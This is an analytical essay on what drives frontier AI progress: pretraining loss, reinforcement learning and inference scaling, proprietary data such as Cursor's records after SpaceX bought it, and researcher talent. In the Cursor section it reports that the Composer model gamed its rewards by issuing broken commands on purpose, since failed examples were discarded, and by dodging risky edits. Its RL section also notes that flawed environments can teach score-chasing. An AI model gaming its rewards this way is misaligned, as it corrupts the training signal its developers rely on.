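OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training compute. Raschka has asked for the same plot against FLOP. He also mentions the amount of code in the training mix as an ordinary source of pretraining gains. The test set is code, so more code in training would lower the measured loss even if the model improved at nothing else.

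A rough calculation suggests that compute could account for the whole fall in loss since GPT-4. The result depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach on this code, which nobody knows. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 5 times the effective compute if that minimum is 0.3, and about 40 times if it is 0.6. The formula's exponents come from web text and may not suit code. Still, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so more than three years of growth could cover either figure. Strangely, most of the improvement came in 2026.

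Earlier problems at OpenAI may explain the timing. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described Spud, the new base model behind GPT-5.5, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI solved the problems, it could apply the methods it had accumulated and put its unused compute to work within months. gw isn't certain that this happened but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, the steep line after February is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI now discovers new methods.

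The individual models fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. OpenAI had therefore reached GPT-5.5's loss a year earlier, with a model too expensive for most uses. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI also built many of its releases on a few base models. Reusing base models would keep the line flat even while methods improved, and so would using better methods to make a cheaper model with the same loss.

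The chart may also contain measurement errors. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss rises from 0.91 to about 1.01. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart understates progress in 2024 and exaggerates the contrast with 2026, but the tokenizer change would not explain the recent fall.

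Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the curves can't show whose pretraining is better. Anthropic's weaker acceleration fits gw's account, since a lab that hadn't stalled would have no backlog to release.

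### How long a method stays exclusive

A better method gives a lab an advantage only until its rivals have something as good. The two largest gains in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gave the labs behind them no lasting advantage, because the labs published their work. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in 2022.

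Labs are more secretive now. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to release even its loss figures because they help competitors see where it stands, and Kaplan confirms that labs rarely share such data. But rivals work on the same problems and read the same public research, and they can see from a new model what is possible even if its developer explains nothing.

The value of a head start depends on how fast methods improve. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a lab whose methods are m months ahead has an advantage of g^(m/12):

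| Lead in methods | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 6 months | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| 12 months | 3× | 10× |

The slower rate is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The faster one comes from a rumor about current labs that Davidson mentions. He guesses that the labs calculate how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's model. This slightly overstates the gains from scale-dependent methods, because this year's model is also bigger. In his invented example, a gain of about 3 falls to 2.5 when both years' methods are given last year's compute.

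Leads in capability have become short. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. These figures suggest that a secret method now rarely keeps a lab in first place for long, although they don't measure secrecy directly, since a rival can also catch up by using more compute or a different method.

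A second lab may take much longer to get the full benefit of a method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong page that is still active, compares each company's progress on the index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI helping with research. The index data are too sparse to show which explanation is right, but on nostalgebraist's account OpenAI benefited from the method about a year before Anthropic did, even though its existence was public knowledge.

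Methods can also leak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if labs agreed to cap pretraining loss but kept improving their algorithms, they would accumulate unused methods that others could steal. However, a stolen method that works best at large scale is worth much less without the chips to run it.

A lab can stay ahead on algorithms even if rivals match each new method within months, as long as it keeps finding more. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a permanent six-month lead is equivalent to having 1.7 times the compute, which is more than OpenAI's estimated advantage over Anthropic in total compute capacity at the end of 2025.

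## What do reinforcement learning and inference add after pretraining?

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in 2024, had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, about 0.904 on OpenAI's own code. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, 机器之心 reports. Pretraining scaling laws can't explain that difference, most of which came from reinforcement learning (RL) and from the reasoning that RL taught o1 to write out before answering.

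### How RL turns a text predictor into a reasoning model

A lab starts with a pretrained model and a large collection of tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. Labs use many variants, but one round of a common version works like this:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, say 16, and writes out its reasoning each time. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
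2. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program ignores the reasoning.
3. The lab subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The training software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the positive attempts more likely and those in the negative attempts less likely.
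5. The lab repeats this with a great many other problems.

In symbols, the adjustment from one round is

change in weights ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ ln p(attempt i)

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score, and ∇ ln p(attempt i) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely.

A model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without being shown how. Attempts in which it checks a step or abandons a hopeless approach are correct slightly more often, so training makes these habits more common. Longer attempts leave more room for them, so the reasoning tends to get longer as training goes on.

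The third step shows why RL still depends on pretraining. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the weights don't change. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, that chance is under 2%, and the lab wastes nearly all the compute it uses on that problem. A better pretrained model can therefore learn from harder problems.

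Labs also use RL on tasks without a single right answer. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited interview with an OpenAI researcher, covers the move from verifiable rewards to judging what is useful to people, which is harder to score. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments (sets of tasks with their own tools and scoring rules), and Kaplan warns that a flaw in one can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the job. A lab with more chips can run more attempts, but it also needs people who can design good tasks and graders.

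### Why a model does better when it writes more

A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, however hard the question is. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning first gives it about 10,000 times as much computation before it answers. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on intermediate results.

Extra reasoning also gives the model more chances to find a correct solution. Suppose an approach works 30% of the time and the model can recognize a correct solution. Five independent tries raise its chance of success to 83%, and ten raise it to 97%. If it can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks one at random, its chance stays at 30% no matter how many times it tries. Real tries are less independent because a model often repeats its mistakes, but the example shows why extra inference helps more with code and math than with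 work that is hard to judge.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 could benefit from extra reasoning only up to the lengths they had reached in RL training. If a model's training attempts never exceeded 100,000 tokens, a million tokens would help it no more than 100,000. Newer models can keep improving well past their training lengths, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He believes labs began to master it only in the past twelve months, and perhaps only in some fields.

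Tillman measures a ceiling and a slope from a reference point N, chosen so that tasks using at most N FLOP each accounted for 99% of training compute. He uses 99% rather than the largest task so that one enormous task can't distort the result. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier trend would predict. If a model gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute below N but gains only 5 for the next tenfold, its slope there is 0.5. Outsiders can rarely calculate either number, because they don't know how much compute a lab used on each training task.

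Scores from 2025 are consistent with an early ceiling on gains from inference compute. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more inference compute per answer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o3-pro scores 147.5 compared with 147.1 for o3, and GPT-5 Pro scores 150.3 compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. Both gains are well within the margin of error, although the difference could be larger on the hardest tasks. A small gain can still set a record. Of the seven OpenAI models that set a new high on the index between April 2025 and March 2026, four were Pro versions.

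Top-ranked models now use a great deal of inference. Claude Fable 5.2 needed 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to take first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Spending that much would make little sense if the model stopped improving after a few minutes.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan argued on December 4, 2026 that pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable, relying on comparisons like the one between GPT-4o and o1. The table gives the figures from his post as 机器之心 reports them.

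| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. The index is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and too few results link the internal and public data to compare its scores directly with Epoch's. The units are arbitrary. Globaia notes that Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Against that 20-point difference, the 12 points between GPT-4.5 and o3 are a large gap, and the higher-scoring model has the worse loss.

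The same figures show how much pretraining can add. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. If the two gains added up, GPT-4.5 with o3's later training would have scored about 159. OpenAI didn't reach that level on Epoch's index until March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Pro. The two scales don't match exactly, and nobody knows whether the gains would have added up, but the estimate suggests that OpenAI missed a large improvement because it couldn't combine them in early 2025.

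RL isn't the only cause of the differences at equal loss. Anthropic could have changed anything after pretraining between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, including the example answers it trained on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering, and Anthropic tested its models in their best internal configuration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 140.5 therefore probably reflects both RL and extra inference. Their effects are hard to separate because RL makes long reasoning useful.

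Progress across frontier models also sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. April is a few months before o1 came out, so reasoning models can explain the whole ECI change only if it began somewhat later than estimated. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's early speed-up let it overtake its rivals and stay ahead for a while. If large-scale RL caused that speed-up, it determined which lab led in that period.

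### What better pretraining still buys

Pachocki puts pretraining at the center of the same history. He writes that AI developers use many methods, but are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a compressor on a large amount of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits. A token with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, so a loss of 0.91 corresponds to 1.31 bits per token and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10. To predict code that well, a model must have learned a good deal about what the code does.

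The way RL works gives this view some support, since RL can reinforce only what a model already does some of the time. Anthropic's recent models support it too. 机器之心 gives these figures for 2026:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
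| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss ranked these models well, with only one neighboring pair out of order. But lower loss may not have caused the higher scores, because Anthropic was presumably improving its RL over the same months. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rose 4.7 points while loss barely changed.

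Loss also does not measure the benefit of reasoning. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so the measure is the same whether a model answers at once or works on the problem for an hour. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's chart that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size. GPT-4 scored 122 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155, with nearly the same reported loss. The switch of tokenizers may hide some pretraining progress in that period, but probably not enough to explain so large a gain.

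Both chief scientists favor a measure that suits their company. OpenAI's loss has fallen especially fast in 2026, as Cotra and Denain found, while Anthropic's index puts Fable 5.2 three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. (Anthropic tested OpenAI's models only in their public configurations.)

An estimate from outside the two companies falls between their positions. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted this equation:

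ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

Among models whose base models predict text equally well, as measured by perplexity, scores rose by c = 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year, so c was 52% of the open frontier's rate (interval 35% to 75%).

That leaves about half of the progress for better pretraining. But the release date stands in for everything else that improved over those 18 months, including RL, longer reasoning and training on the outputs of stronger models. The share linked to release date could be lower for the leading labs, which have no stronger models to train on, or higher, because they spend far more on RL. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models.

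He found similar results whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other material. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve looks good merely because its newer models trained on more code.

METR's hypothesis about extra output tokens divides progress in a similar way. In the December 5 note that Techkoll summarizes, METR writes that OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between a strong base model and good use of those tokens. Epoch's index and METR's own both let models use output tokens flexibly. Better use of tokens could therefore have raised scores in 2024 and 2025 while loss was flat, and better pretraining could have become the main source of gains since. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

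### Cost per task

When a model can improve its answers by using more tokens, its score means little without the cost. An attempt costs roughly the number of tokens times the price per token. A model that costs twice as much per token but needs a quarter of the tokens is half as expensive to use. If failures are easy to spot, the customer's average cost per finished job is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. An attempt that costs $1 and works half the time comes to $2 per finished job, the same as one that costs $1.80 and works 90% of the time.

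Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving about every three months. Some drops are faster. In November, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A drop that large would take nine months at the average rate, but Epoch was still using GPT-6 Astra to represent OpenAI in its October tests.

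Cheaper inference helps even a lab that cares only about capability. For the price of one attempt by GPT-6 Astra, a customer can buy six by GPT-6.2 Sol and keep the best. It also helps the lab in training, because generating RL attempts requires inference. If the lab can generate attempts for 15% of the previous cost, it can run more than six times as many on the same budget, or run the same number and use the freed chips for something else.

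Outsiders can see what a lab charges for a model but not what it pays to run it, and a lab can cut its price to win customers without any technical improvement. An efficiency lead is also short-lived at the current pace. When costs fall 13-fold a year, a lab three months behind pays only about 1.9 times as much for the same result.

### Less compute, or compute in other places?

RL has clearly weakened the idea that the largest pretraining run wins. Whether it has reduced the need for compute depends on how long the training tasks are. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Pretraining it on 20 tokens per parameter requires 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. In RL, each token costs about 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 more to learn from. With 16 attempts per problem, the lab would have to work through:

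| Length of each attempt | Problems before RL uses as much compute as pretraining |
|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 4.7 million |
| 1 million tokens | 94,000 |

RL takes more compute on tasks that occupy an agent for hours than on short math problems. In the simple version of RL described above, each million-token attempt at a long task produces only one score to learn from, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token. The compute RL needs should therefore rise steeply as labs train models for longer work, unless they find ways to score partial progress.

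McCandlish puts most of the year's Claude models at less than 10^26 FLOP, including RL, so Anthropic's totals have stayed modest so far. But Kaplan counts RL among the reasons labs need so much compute.

Labs can also substitute one stage for another. Kaplan predicts that if labs agreed to cap pretraining loss, they would train smaller base models with much more RL, and might even slip ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. A lab short of chips for pretraining can also use more RL on a smaller model, unless the base model fails too many problems to learn from them.

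Inference requires compute beyond the training budget. Even a lab that trains an excellent model cheaply needs chips each time someone, including its own researchers, asks the model to think for 45 minutes. If two labs have equally good models, the one with more chips for inference can get more work out of its model by letting it think longer or running more copies at once.

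## Does proprietary data give a lab an edge?

Two labs with the same chips and methods can produce different models if one has better data. According to Axios, Musk had high hopes for Grok 4.7 because he assumed it would get more training on "a massive trove of SpaceX data". SpaceX also bought Cursor, whose coding tools record how programmers work with AI.

Labs use four kinds of data, and rivals can get some of them much more easily than others.

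| Kind of data | Who has it | How labs use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Every lab can collect most of it | Pretraining |
| Owned or licensed collections | Google has YouTube and scanned books, SpaceXAI has X posts, Tesla has driving video | Pretraining, video models, looking up recent events |
| Records of product use | Any company with a popular AI product | Extra pretraining, rewards for RL, choosing what to train on |
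| Purchased tasks and expert work | Any lab that pays | RL, examples to imitate, testing |

### Web pages and company archives

Since every lab can collect the public web, most of the advantage in public data comes from choosing and cleaning the text. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from six years of better public datasets, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a lab whose datasets are a year ahead would have an advantage worth about 50% more training compute. But their experiments were far smaller than a frontier run and did not measure what private data adds.

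Google can collect more data than its rivals. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* rated Google's data the best of the five largest technology companies in June 2025, partly because no website can risk blocking the crawler behind Google Search. It also linked YouTube to the strength of Veo, Google's video generator, which seemed unmatched at the time.

More data helps little if it resembles what a lab already has. By the Chinchilla formula, 10% more text of the same quality reduces the penalty for limited data by about 3%, which lowers total loss by roughly 0.004 for a model like Chinchilla. To give a lab an edge, a private collection therefore has to contain something the web lacks.

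X posts probably don't contain much of that. FutureSearch calls them "narrow", and Musk has said that rivals had already scraped X. Newer posts help Grok answer questions about current events, but it can look them up without being trained on them. Grok took first place on public rankings twice in 2025, each time briefly and after an exceptionally large training run, so exclusive access to X is a poor explanation for either lead. It is unclear how much Tesla's driving video adds to a language model, and it seems more likely to help robots and cars.

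FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last for data but first for model quality, and concluded that data matters less than people think. It also ranked Anthropic last for compute, so by the same reasoning compute would hardly matter either. The ranking also gave Google and Meta credit for data from services such as Gmail and Instagram, which is probably less useful for teaching a model to program than a much smaller set of good coding tasks.

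### Buying tasks and expertise

Many of those tasks come from specialist vendors. A vendor builds an RL environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and writes tasks to do in it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for Epoch AI, report that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Labs use the tasks mainly for RL, but also save successful attempts as examples for a model to imitate.

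Vendors also recruit professionals to teach and grade models. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026) reports that Mercor, one of the largest of these vendors, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would buy about a million hours of work in six months even if all of them earned $400 an hour.

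Estimates for individual labs vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments. It forecast that labs' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $1 billion is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

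Data can matter even if labs spend little on it, because bad tasks waste time on expensive chips. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells environments, that a lab uses about $2,400 of compute on each task during RL, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize gains if labs believe this, but the reasoning is sound, since a model learns nothing useful from tasks that are far too hard or that it can easily cheat on.

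Training tasks should be neither too hard nor too easy for the model being trained. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want the model to succeed on a task at least 2 to 3% of the time. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so a lab needs a steady supply of harder tasks.

Good tasks are hard to produce in large numbers. OpenAI checked 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). The same article reports that labs have begun to blacklist poor data suppliers and to train models with and without purchased data to calculate its return. These comparisons could show what the data is worth at the frontier, but labs have little reason to publish the results.

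### Cursor and the feedback loop

A company with a popular AI product can record what people ask for and whether they keep the result. If it trains on these records, the model should improve and attract more users, who then supply more records. Rivals with fewer users would fall further behind. Coding is a good place to test this argument, because programmers visibly accept, edit or delete what a model writes.

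Cursor has published unusually detailed results. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it on users' responses. In a simplified version, the model gets +0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 if it makes no suggestion. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward is

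0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model learns to make a suggestion only when the suggestion has at least a 25% chance of being right. Cursor releases each new version to users, collects their responses and trains the model again, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes the product less annoying but is a different skill from solving harder problems.

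The gains were smaller when Cursor applied the method to Composer, its model for longer coding jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that in a test on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The process can produce a new version every five hours, so small gains could add up. But Composer learned to exploit the rewards. When it expected to fail a task, it sometimes issued a broken command on purpose, because the team was discarding those examples. It also avoided risky edits by asking the user questions instead.

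Neither experiment varied the number of users, so they don't show how much ten times as many would add. Feedback of this kind is noisy and only works in large batches, so a product needs many users to benefit from it. The leading labs all have enough.

Having users first did not keep GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, ahead of its rivals. By 2022 it had a filter that scored its suggestions before showing them, and Cursor's researchers guess that Microsoft trained the filter on which suggestions users accepted. Stratechery judged that Cursor and other newcomers had still overtaken Copilot by mid-2025. Anthropic's rise started with its model, Claude. FutureSearch thought early in 2026 that Anthropic probably wasn't ahead even on coding data, although Claude was already the best model at coding. Claude's usage grew hugely soon afterwards, which may help Anthropic keep that lead.

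### What SpaceX got from Cursor

Cursor had users but no large pretrained model of its own, so it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first gave the model more pretraining, mostly on code, then used RL in simulated Cursor sessions, with a mix of tasks that matched what users commonly ask for. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

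This is good evidence that a company can get close to the frontier in one field by specializing, but weaker evidence that private data helps. In one experiment, the team trained three versions of a smaller model on different amounts of extra code, then gave each the same RL. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards. This shows that more training on code helps, but the team didn't compare Cursor's own records with the same amount of public code.

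In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). It chose to buy in June and completed the purchase in August, according to Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026). kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* argues that SpaceX had compute but lacked Cursor's data, harness and experienced researchers, while Cursor lacked compute. The price is a poor guide to the value of the data, because it also covered a fast-growing business and its staff. SpaceX paid in shares when the market valued it at $2.64 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), so it gave up only about 2% of its value.

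SpaceXAI and Cursor trained Grok 4.5, the first result of their deal, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with AI agents (Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*). The model's big jump on the Artificial Analysis index is the best sign so far that the deal helped. But they also trained it on science problems and research papers, and used reinforcement learning on tasks too hard for frontier models, so Cursor's data may explain only part of the jump. Cursor left its in-house test out of the comparison because the test draws on Cursor's codebase, and the model had accidentally been trained on part of that code.

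Results for Grok 4.7, from Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, do not show an advantage concentrated in coding:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 51.8% | 41.7% |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 71.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long jobs on a command line) | 37.6% | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% |
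| Harvey's legal test | 19.6% | 6.7% | 2.5% |

Grok 4.7 did best against its rivals in law and electrical engineering, where Cursor's records are of little use. A decisive edge from those records should appear in the first three rows. The data was not enough to put Grok first at coding, though Grok might have done worse without it, and Cursor chose which tests to publish. Cursor attributes the improvement over Grok 4.6 to a larger base model and a longer RL run on harder tasks.

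### Why data rarely stays exclusive

Competing labs often buy data from the same vendors. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also hopes to sell to Chinese developers. The six largest Chinese labs already spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. SemiAnalysis notes that Scale AI sold to all the major labs before Meta mostly absorbed it.

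A lab can pay to keep a task or environment to itself. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much, roughly what a vendor could earn by selling the same work to four or five labs. A rival can still order something similar from another company. This may be one reason labs now build more environments themselves, which also keeps their training priorities confidential.

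Even records of product use are for sale. 虎嗅网 reports that when the founder of a profitable Chinese AI app asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend told him to give up the product and sell its data. A record of one user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan. A lab with few users but plenty of money can therefore buy some of the data that the feedback loop is supposed to give only to leading labs.

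Models can also produce training data. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified problems and how to check the solutions, then had large groups of AI agents build and test the training environments. Cursor estimates that some of these would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Labs can also train on a rival's outputs. Synthetic data makes human-written archives less valuable, but it gives an advantage to labs with stronger models and more compute, because they can make more of it.

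Privacy terms also limit the feedback loop. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised not to train on business customers' data by default, and Cursor has offered a privacy mode that keeps users' code out of training. It is unclear how much usage data this leaves for training. The loss could be serious, because companies give AI agents many of the long professional tasks that labs most want to learn from.

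## How much depends on researchers, and what changes as AI does their work?

A lab can buy chips and training tasks, but its researchers decide which experiments to run on them. If each test of an idea uses $1 million of compute and 5% of ideas work, the lab pays an average of $20 million for each improvement. A team whose ideas work 10% of the time pays $10 million, so its better judgment, which researchers call taste, is worth as much as doubling the compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites as examples of taste two inventions from DeepSeek, which had far less compute than its American rivals. One of them, GRPO, is a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

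Skilled engineers also get more computation from the same chips. Raising utilization in Grok's training from the reported 11% to 40%, for example, would have had the same effect as using 3.6 times as many chips.

Labs pay researchers so much partly because good researchers make better use of expensive compute. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, enough to rent about 20 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. If 5,000 people had shared them equally, each would have had about 170, which would cost almost nine junior salaries a year at the same rate. Someone who used that share 10% more efficiently would have saved the company nearly one junior salary a year.

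Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month. With 14 monthly payments a year, that comes to $100,000–200,000. Epoch AI finds that the two American labs pay about twice as much, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Chinese researchers come to the United States for the compute and the strong colleagues as well as the pay. This makes it hard to separate the effect of talent from that of compute. OpenAI and Google, for example, had both excellent researchers and plenty of chips when they developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

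Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Kaplan and McCandlish worked out the first scaling laws at OpenAI, then helped found Anthropic the following year. Epoch AI doubts that such moves do much to help weaker labs catch up, since researchers move in both directions. Rivals can also often learn enough to build something similar without hiring anyone. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1.

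Talent is hard to measure separately from results, because people judge researchers partly by the models they have built. FutureSearch ranks Anthropic first for talent, but that ranking may reflect the quality of Claude as much as the skill of Anthropic's researchers. A company that suddenly replaces many of its researchers gives better evidence of how much they matter.

### Meta's expensive rebuild

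Meta had plenty of chips when it released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025, but the launch was a disappointment. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth. Mark Zuckerberg then overhauled the company's AI work. According to Axios, he invested $14.3 billion in the data-labeling company Scale AI and brought in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort.

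In the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could expect packages that large. Even 50 packages of $100 million would cost $5 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

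Some of the new recruits soon left, including two who returned to OpenAI within weeks. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. Yann LeCun, its best-known AI scientist, then left to start his own company.

The new team's models improved steadily in 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced a model for tool use and coding in July. A month later an employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the frontier labs. On October 12 it released its strongest models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports these scores on the Artificial Analysis index:

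| Model | Score in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |

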